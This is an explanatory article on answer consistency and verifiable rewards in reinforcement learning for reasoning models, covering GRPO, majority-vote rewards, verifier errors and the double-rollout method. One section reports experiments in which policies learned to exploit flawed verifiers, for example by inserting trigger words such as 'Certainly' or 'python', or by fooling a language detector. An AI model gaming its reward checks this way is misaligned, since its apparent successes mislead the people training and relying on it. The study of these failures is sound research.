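# Answer consistency across repeated samples as a training reward for language-model reasoning, and when it misleads

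## Background: sampled answers, rewards and repeated attempts

Answer consistency is the degree to which a language model reaches the same final answer when it works through the same question several times. Researchers first used it to get better answers from models they had already trained. Since about 2022 they have also used it as a training reward, a number that determines which responses training makes more likely. Two different rewards have similar names. One compares each sample with a known correct answer and favours answers that the model reaches reliably. The other is used without known correct answers and rewards samples for matching one another. Both exist because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

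### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and randomly samples the next token from them. All later probabilities depend on that token, so a different draw near the start can change the rest of a long solution.

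A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the standard formula, in which u is a token's logit, t is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

p(token) = exp(u / t) / Σ exp(u′ / t)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the most likely token's probability rises to 87% and the least likely token's falls below 2%. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose likely tokens more often, so its text varies less.

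At temperature 0 the model always takes the top token, so the same prompt should always give the same response, but in practice it often does not. An engineering post, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. It also cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. The variation was largest for reasoning models, whose long solutions give an early difference more steps in which to grow.

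A rollout is one complete response, including its reasoning and final answer. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over rollouts for a given prompt, and training changes that distribution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts rollout length at roughly 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and more than 30,000 for some hard competition problems.

For any question, the policy has some probability p of producing a rollout that ends in the right answer. One rollout gives little information about p, because a correct answer could come from a policy that succeeds 95% of the time or from one that succeeds 25% of the time. The share of correct rollouts among n samples estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.25 is about 0.15 with 8 samples and 0.05 with 64. Eight samples are enough to distinguish the 95% policy from the 25% one, but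 not to rank two policies with middling success rates.

### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a verifier, a function that checks answers against an answer key. A rollout earns a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the key is a known solution, and in programming it is usually a set of tests that the code must pass (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). A reward computed from the key is called the gold reward.

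The usual method for updating the policy from rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO and its variants the mainstream approach for reasoning models. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network about as large as the policy to predict how much reward a partial response will earn, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a learned reward model to score rollouts. Using GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards became famous through DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025.

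A small problem shows how the method works. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, use a restaurant bill: a family orders one appetiser at 10 dollars and four main courses at 20 dollars each, then tips 20% of the total. The food costs 90 dollars and the tip is 18, so the answer is 108. Suppose that the policy produces eight rollouts and only two of them end in 108. The verifier returns 1 for those two and 0 for the other six. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout:

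Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a simple closed form of the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If p̂ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, a correct rollout gets √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and a wrong one gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Rollouts with the rarer outcome always get the larger weight in absolute value. With one correct rollout in eight, that rollout gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38; with seven correct, the one wrong rollout gets −2.65. The weights in a group sum to zero, as in the restaurant example, where 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to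 rounding.

The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write its direction for one prompt as

g = Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout yᵢ on prompt x, and ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that would raise that probability fastest. GRPO adds two brakes. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. It also charges a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

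If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Training therefore needs samples that differ. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, and training runs keep the temperature well above zero. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) used 0.6 for some models and 1.0 for others.

The other property is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a correct rollout of 10,000 tokens, every token gets +1.73, including any in a false start or an unsupported guess. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. The verifier checks only the final answer, and the formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning would lead to that answer again.

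### Voting among samples

Researchers used repeated sampling to answer questions before they used it for training. In 2022 the usual practice was to show a model a few worked solutions, so that it wrote out its reasoning, and to take the most likely token at every step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the worked solutions but sampled many different lines of reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, needs no answer key and no extra training.

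With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model rated its correct and incorrect solutions as about equally likely.

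The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. In the restaurant example, two rollouts out of eight give 108. That is enough to win if the six wrong rollouts end in six different totals, but if three of them end in 96, then 96 wins. Drawing more samples will not help if 96 is the policy's most likely answer. Voting also doesn't help when a model almost never finds the right answer. UL2-20B, the smallest model in the study, scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

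Within months, Huang and colleagues extended voting from answering questions to training models. They had PaLM-540B write 32 solutions to each training question, kept the solutions that ended in the most frequent answer and fine-tuned the model on them, without using an answer key. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured with voting both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer consistent answers over inconsistent ones. Zuo and colleagues then replaced the verifier in RLVR with the vote, so that a rollout earns a reward of 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

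### Reproducible answers and repeated answers

That substitution changes what repeated samples measure. With an answer key, the share of rollouts that match the key estimates p, the probability that an attempt is right. (A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that k attempts all succeed.) Without a key, one can only compute the share of rollouts that give the most frequent answer, which estimates how concentrated the policy's answers are. The second share is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only when no wrong answer is more frequent than the right one. More sampling makes the estimate of concentration more precise but does not close the gap.

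The table uses the restaurant bill to illustrate all the combinations. Its wrong answer, 96, comes from a rollout in Huang and colleagues' paper that leaves out the appetiser and adds a 20% tip to 80 dollars. The counts are invented.

| | Most rollouts give this answer | Few rollouts give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 108 | Seven of eight rollouts end in 108. The policy solves the problem reliably. | Two of eight end in 108 and the rest are scattered. Either of the two would pass a check, but the success is partly luck. |
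| Wrong: 96 | Seven of eight end in 96. The policy leaves out the appetiser nearly every time. | Two of eight end in 96 and the rest are scattered. The omission is one slip among several. |

Checking a single rollout against the key shows whether its answer is correct (the row), but not whether repeated attempts agree (the column). Counting agreement without a key gives the column but not the row. Seven rollouts ending in 108 get the same count as seven ending in 96, so a majority-vote reward would reinforce either answer equally strongly. Finding the right cell requires both a key and several rollouts.

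How often the lower left cell occurs depends on the model and the questions. On the GSM8K training problems, Huang and colleagues found that the more of PaLM's 32 solutions agreed, the more likely the majority answer was to be correct, and that wrong majority answers tended to have low agreement. Agreement was therefore evidence of correctness on these problems, but PaLM's majority answer was right on most of them.

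On harder questions, consistency can stay high while accuracy falls. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each in four versions, and asked for every answer five times at temperature 0. The models were right 52.5% of the time. Their consistency averaged about 0.87 on an index that equals 1 when all five answers match and loses 0.2 for each change of answer. Half of the versions contained an irrelevant passage. In the versions that asked for an explanation, adding the passage cut accuracy by about a fifth, from 62.2% to 49.1%, while consistency barely moved, from 0.878 to 0.869. Temperature 0 removes most of the random variation, so these figures probably overstate how closely rollouts would agree at the temperatures used in training.

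## What the reward for a single sampled answer gets wrong

Because a verifier checks only the final answer, it can reward bad reasoning and fail to reward good reasoning. If a restaurant bill comes to 108, a rollout that guesses 108 earns the full reward, while one that works out the bill correctly but then writes 180 earns nothing. Verifiers also sometimes mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and extra samples do much less to correct these errors than the errors about reasoning.

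### Lucky guesses and late slips

Suppose that half of a policy's reasoning traces for some problem are sound and lead to the right answer 95% of the time. The other half are inconclusive, and the model ends them with a guess that is right 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the share of guesses among the rewarded rollouts is

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.125 / 0.6 ≈ 21%

So about one in five of the rollouts that training makes more likely is a guess. The opposite error is rarer in this example, where about 6% of the unrewarded rollouts contain sound reasoning but end with a mistake.

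Over many samples these errors partly cancel. At a success rate of 60%, GRPO gives a right answer +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. A guess with a 25% chance of being right gets 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.75 × 1.22 = −0.71 on average, while a sound trace gets +0.71, so training favours sound reasoning in the long run.

The problem gets worse as sound reasoning becomes rarer. If only a tenth of the traces are sound and the rest are still guesses with a 25% chance of being right, guesses make up about 70% of the rewarded rollouts. In 43% of cases, a group of eight rollouts has no sound trace, and in nine out of ten of those groups at least one guess is right. So in about 39% of all groups, every rollout with a positive advantage is a lucky guess.

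Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the same problem as a formula. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons validly and ε the probability that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

The second term rewards spurious successes. Ye and colleagues treat ε as a small constant, but a policy might raise it, for instance by learning which answers are common in a set of problems. A small increase in α raises the reward by (1 − ε) times that increase, while an equal increase in ε raises it by (1 − α) times the increase. When α is smaller than ε, which is most likely on hard problems, better guessing therefore raises the reward more than an equal improvement in reasoning.

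A late mistake does more harm in a longer rollout, because more correct tokens are penalized along with it. If a rollout of 10,000 tokens is sound until the last 50, GRPO still lowers the probability of the first 9,950. The penalty for a wrong rollout is largest on problems that the policy almost always solves.

One possible remedy, scoring each step of a solution with a process reward model, can lower accuracy. When Ye and colleagues added these scores to the usual reward in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for plain GRPO, because the policy learned to write long, repetitive steps that scored well.

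### Finishing the same reasoning twice

Real traces aren't labeled as sound reasoning or guesses, so Qian and colleagues cut off the end of a trace and had the model write several new endings. Most of these should reach the original answer if the reasoning already supports it, but many should not if the original ending was a guess.

They tested two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, on problems from the public mathematics dataset DAPO-Math-17k. They kept the first 90% of each rollout's thinking trace, sampled continuations from that point and measured how many reached the correct answer. They grouped the rollouts by length and by whether the original answer was correct, and sorted the problems into three difficulty levels by how often the two models solved them. The verifier made almost no mistakes on these problems, so verifier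 errors explain little of the result.

For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, continuations from the first nine-tenths of the trace were right only 74% of the time on average. Using the earlier example's success rates of 95% for sound traces and 25% for guesses, a mixture of 70% sound traces and 30% guesses would give this average (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.74), though other mixtures would too.

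A substantial fraction of incorrect rollouts had traces from which the model could still reach the right answer, so GRPO would have suppressed useful reasoning. At every difficulty level, continuations from shorter rollouts departed further from the original result, whether that result was correct or incorrect.

Qian and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the tokens in the short correct rollouts are of low quality, which seems too strong. An average of 74% is compatible with most of those traces being sound, and we should expect some drop from 100% whenever we select successes and try again. The drop is still large for a change so late in the trace.

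The link with length may also have more than one cause. A long trace may be more likely to contain its answer before the last tenth. If it does, cutting that tenth removes little that matters, and the continuations would reach the same answer as the original even if that answer started as a guess.

### Why rewards for brevity are risky

Long rollouts take more compute, so developers often reward short ones. In one design that Qian and colleagues tested, the penalty applies only to correct rollouts and depends on how many standard deviations a rollout's length is from the average. Among correct rollouts, this favours the short ones, whose rewards are the least reliable.

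Suppose a group for a hard problem contains two correct rollouts, a sound derivation of 12,000 tokens and a lucky guess after 3,000. Plain GRPO gives them equal advantages. Adding a length penalty gives the guess a higher advantage, so the update makes the model more likely to stop early and guess. On an easy problem where all eight rollouts are correct, the penalized rewards differ only because of length.

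According to Qian and colleagues, training with existing length rewards typically drifts towards short answers and low accuracy, so developers have to pick an early checkpoint. They also cite the Kimi K2.5 team, which found that training under token budgets left the model unable to use longer reasoning on hard problems. To fix this, the team switched the budget penalty on and off during training.

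Qian and colleagues suspect that unreliable short rollouts are the root cause of these failures. A simpler explanation is that hard problems need long reasoning, which the penalty discourages. Both may be true, and the truncation measurement alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Sampling new endings for a reasoning trace shows whether it leads to the same answer again, but a person or another model has to read the steps to check whether they are valid.

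In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven people grade language models' solutions to problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. The graders were former national olympiad medallists or people who held or were working towards a relevant doctorate. On the problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek R1 got 63.2% of the answers right, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of right answers backed by fully correct solutions, at 14.3%. Current models are far stronger than these. The graders also required a complete argument, which is more than a model needs to find the right number.

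The figures are less extreme for easier problems. Ye and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to examine 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one example, the problem is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify the counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The response first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would also tilt the scale, with 3 grams against 8, so the response's deductions from the tilt have no basis. It still gives the right answer of two weighings.

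Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in only 8% of the correct responses that the GRPO-trained model gave to test problems. Ye and colleagues warn that such audits are approximate and can't replace careful human judgement. Even so, the figures suggest that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning, as we would expect from the average advantages in the first example.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. Training on answer correctness raised their average accuracy across five benchmarks, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning consistent with it did not change. The gain came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more frequent.

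Correct answers to harder problems are probably more likely to come with flawed reasoning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning in responses with correct final answers from 0 to 5. Scores were lower on problems that the model rarely solved at the start of training, and lowest on those they call unlearnable, which the model sometimes solved during training but still solved less than 10% of the time at the end. Across three small models, unlearnable problems made up between 17% and 30% of the problems with an initial success rate below 10%.

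In one rollout, the model is asked for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead describes a square, gives two of its corners negative coordinates, calculates an area of 256 and takes an eighth of it. The result is also 32, so the rollout earns the full reward.

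More rewards of this sort did not help. Chen and colleagues ensured that every group of eight contained exactly one correct rollout, reusing old ones where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 rollouts. They attribute the gap to flawed internal representations of these problems. The low reasoning scores also fit a simpler explanation, that many of the rewarded rollouts contained no method that would work again.

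The more answers a model samples, the more likely it is that at least one is correct by luck. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, tested Mathstral-7B on the 2024 AIME, a US competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model was right on 2.2% of single attempts, but within 1,024 attempts it found the right answer to 72% of the problems. Uniform random guessing would find 64%. On four problems, the original model sometimes found the answer and Deng's fine-tuned version never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the original model's reasoning on these problems and found no valid solution to any of them.

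### Random and systematic verifier errors

All of this assumes that the verifier judges the final answer correctly. It can instead accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

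If the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right, their effect is easy to calculate. Let r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average reward is then

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, which leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. As long as J is positive, the average update points in the right direction, and training mostly takes longer.

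Training can succeed despite a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4.

Extra samples reduce sampling noise but do little about systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or response and can recur in every sample. For example, if a checker rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5", it will reject every rollout that gives "1/2", whether there are eight rollouts or 64.

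Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly errors cluster, using 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation within groups was 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling converts a correlation c among k samples into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

For eight rollouts this gives 1.70. With 64, it would rise only to 1.86 if the correlation stayed the same. Xin notes that part of the clustering may come from problem difficulty, which rollouts for one prompt share along with an answer format. The choice between rule-based checkers also seems to matter little in practice. Swapping one of four such checkers for another changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

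### When the policy learns the verifier's mistakes

Systematic errors do the most harm when the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a close variant of GRPO and built specific mistakes into the verifier. The table gives the models' single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

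| The verifier's mistakes during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in responses with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
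| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives acted much like random noise. The policy first learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected and then improved almost as usual. This held even when the verifier rejected every answer in English: Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. (Avoidance must be possible, though. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from there.)

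When the verifier's false positives were systematic, the policy learned to give the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepted. For example, when the verifier accepted answers within a fixed margin of the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the training signal disappeared and accuracy levelled off.

The two keywords had different effects because of the habits that came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" then did the arithmetic mostly correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then an invented output containing an arbitrary number.

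Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give responses containing a trigger. They then repeated the experiment with three-word phrases. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and rewarding it reduced the success rate to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, disappeared during training and did no visible harm.

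A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards steadily pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

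Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on every second step.

These triggers were artificial and the task was simple, although the main results also held for a model with 32 billion parameters. Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language-model judge tended to reward phrases that usually introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

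## Scoring a rollout by sampling new endings

Qian and colleagues test a reasoning trace by sampling new endings for it and counting how many are right. They turned this test into a training method by replacing the reward for the policy's original ending with the average reward of several sampled endings. This takes less compute than an older version of the idea, which makes the same measurement at every step of a solution.

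### The value of a prefix

A prefix is the part of a rollout that remains after its end has gone. Its value is the reward that the policy can expect if it continues from there. If s stands for the prompt and the prefix together, then

V(s) = E[R | s]

With right-or-wrong rewards, V(s) is the probability that a continuation reaches the right answer. At the prompt it equals the success rate p, and after the last token it equals the rollout's reward. The average reward of K continuations gives an unbiased estimate:

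V̂(s) = (R₁ + ... + R_K) / K

In the restaurant bill example, with invented values, the policy solves the problem 25% of the time, so V starts at 0.25. One rollout adds up the food correctly, including the appetiser, which raises V by 0.65, to 0.90. Working out the tip raises V by 0.08, to 0.98, and writing 108 raises it by 0.02, to 1.

These changes add up to 0.75, the reward minus the success rate. GRPO assigns that whole difference to every token (before dividing by the standard deviation), while scoring by prefix values assigns most of it to the first step.

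### From every step to a single cut

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used these estimates to replace PPO's value network. It split each solution into steps, sampled nine continuations from the start of each step, and credited every token in a step with the change in estimated value from the start of the step to its end. It used the continuations only to estimate value and trained on the original rollout alone. A 2015 algorithm worked in much the same way, but it needed an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is rare in reinforcement learning. With a language model, feeding the earlier text back in is enough.

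Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the value network by estimating the true value at each step from 256 continuations. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Training with sampled values gave higher accuracy than PPO or GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but the method matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO needed for the larger model and about a third for the smaller.

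The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and the number of extra tokens to sample grows quickly with response length. Suppose a rollout has n equal steps and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Sampling K continuations at every boundary between steps then generates K(n − 1)/2 times as many tokens as the rollout contains. With K = 9, a 500-token solution in five steps requires another 9,000 tokens, while a 20,000-token trace with steps of the same length requires about 18 million.

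Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, measured values at fewer points. They placed segment boundaries by counting tokens to which the policy had assigned low probability, because the reasoning could have gone another way there. On GSM8K, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Much of this gain came from a separate change, which was to update only the low-probability tokens. GRPO with that change reached 53.6%, so the segment values added about three points.

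For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues arranged the samples in a tree. The policy writes six openings, six continuations of each opening and six endings for each continuation. The value of a branch is the average value of the branches that grow from it, and every branch also serves as training data. On MATH-500, a model trained this way scored 73.6% with a limit of 2K tokens, against 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32K tokens, it scored 84.8% against GRPO's 84.0%, so it seems mainly to have learned to reach its answers sooner.

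Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, still consider sampling too computationally demanding for training with long contexts and many measuring points, so they use the model itself to approximate the credit without generating more text. It is also unclear how much the extra samples improve results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, compared several methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. Across five benchmarks, VinePPO averaged 44.6% and segment policy optimization 44.8%, both ahead of the 43.7% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. But DAPO reached 45.1% in a run with matched compute, so using the extra compute for ordinary training worked at least as well.

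### The double-rollout algorithm

Qian and colleagues cut each rollout in only one place. A training step covers 128 prompts, and for each prompt the algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts.
2. The algorithm cuts each rollout after 90% of its thinking trace, and the policy writes eight continuations from that point. A continuation can have at most a tenth as many tokens as the original trace, plus a buffer of 1,000 tokens for mathematics or 4,000 for programming.
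3. The verifier checks the eight new answers, and their average reward replaces the original reward.
4. GRPO's formula converts the 16 averages into advantages.
5. If a rollout has a positive advantage but a wrong answer, one of its correct continuations takes its place in the update. (There is always at least one, since its average would otherwise be zero.)

For example, with four rollouts instead of 16, averages of 1, 0.25, 0.625 and 0 have a mean of 0.469 and a standard deviation of 0.379.

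| Original answer | Correct continuations | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under double rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 of 8 | +1 | +1.40 |
| Right | 2 of 8 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 5 of 8 | −1 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | 0 of 8 | −1 | −1.24 |

The second rollout's answer was right but probably a guess, and training now makes that rollout less likely. The third went wrong near the end, so one of its five correct continuations replaces it and training makes that version more likely.

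An average of eight samples is still a rough estimate, with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/8), which is at most 0.18. If the true values in the example were 1, 0.25, 0.625 and 0, the third rollout would score below the group mean in about 11% of fresh sets of continuations.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) tests how many continuations are enough for diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, the average error compared with a 32-sample reference fell from 0.29 with two continuations to 0.07 with eight and 0.06 with 16. With eight, the estimated change in value between successive points had the same sign as in the reference 92% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations as the reference.

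### What the averaging changes

The value of a prefix is its average reward over all possible endings. Replacing the reward with an estimate of that value therefore leaves the average push on the prefix's tokens the same, apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The benefit is less noise. The variance of the reward has two parts:

Var(R) = Var(V) + E[V(1 − V)]

The first part of the variance comes from differences between prefixes, and the second comes from randomness in the sampled endings. Averaging over eight endings reduces the second part to an eighth of what it would be with one.

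In the previous section's policy, half the traces are sound and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half end in guesses that succeed 25% of the time. The variance in success is 0.24, and luck accounts for almost half of it. Under GRPO, a guess gets a positive advantage 25% of the time. If it is scored on eight continuations instead, it needs at least five correct ones to beat the average of 0.6, which happens about 3% of the time.

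A rollout's new score comes entirely from other endings, not from the last tenth of its own thinking trace or its final response. A good ending and a bad one therefore get the same advantage if they follow the same prefix, so on average steps 1 to 4 don't train the policy in how to finish. Step 5 partly makes up for this by ensuring that every rollout with a positive advantage ends in a right answer. Qian and colleagues report that this replacement helps, but they give no figures for training without it.

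Averaging also creates a training signal where GRPO has none. If all 16 rollouts are right, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. But if one of their 128 continuations fails, that rollout's average drops below the others, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.87. It would get the same advantage under GRPO if it were the only wrong rollout of the 16, which seems a harsh penalty for a prefix that succeeded seven times out of eight.

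### Results

Qian and colleagues trained each of two models once on mathematics and once on programming. They compared double rollout with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO using 128 rollouts per prompt, which matches the number of continuations. The programming benchmark is LiveCodeBench (LCB), and v5 and v6 are successive versions of it.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
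|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before training | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Double rollout | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, before training | 92.5% | 83.8% | 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 93.3% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
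| GRPO, 128 rollouts | 90.4% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Double rollout | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 76.8% | 72.1% |

The largest gains over ordinary GRPO are Nemotron's on the two later AIMEs, where it scores 93.8% against GRPO's 89.2% in 2025 and 95.4% against 91.5% in 2026. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each gap is a little over one problem.

Double rollout had the highest combined score in all four settings, but on LCB v6 it trailed ordinary GRPO by 0.2 points for Nemotron and GRPO with 128 rollouts by 2.0 points for Qwen.

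Qian and colleagues also chose the checkpoint for each run by its total score on the same benchmarks they report. This inflates the scores of all three methods, especially in runs whose accuracy fluctuates a lot. They don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of a two-point difference is chance.

The runs with 128 rollouts scored lower than ordinary GRPO in eight of the ten comparisons, even though each step used eight times as much compute and so many independent rollouts should reduce both parts of the noise. If less noise isn't enough to help, something else probably contributes to double rollout's gains. Two candidates are replacing wrong endings and the extra signal from prompts where every rollout is right.

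Eight continuations, each a tenth as long as the trace, add about 80% to its length, and there are also eight final responses, so double rollout roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text. But it often needs fewer steps. GRPO reached its best accuracy after 30, 45, 44 and 45 steps in the four settings, and double rollout after 30, 18, 16 and 30. If each double-rollout step takes as much compute as two GRPO steps, double rollout used less compute in two settings and more in the other two. This slightly overstates its compute, since the extra continuations add to generation but not to the update.

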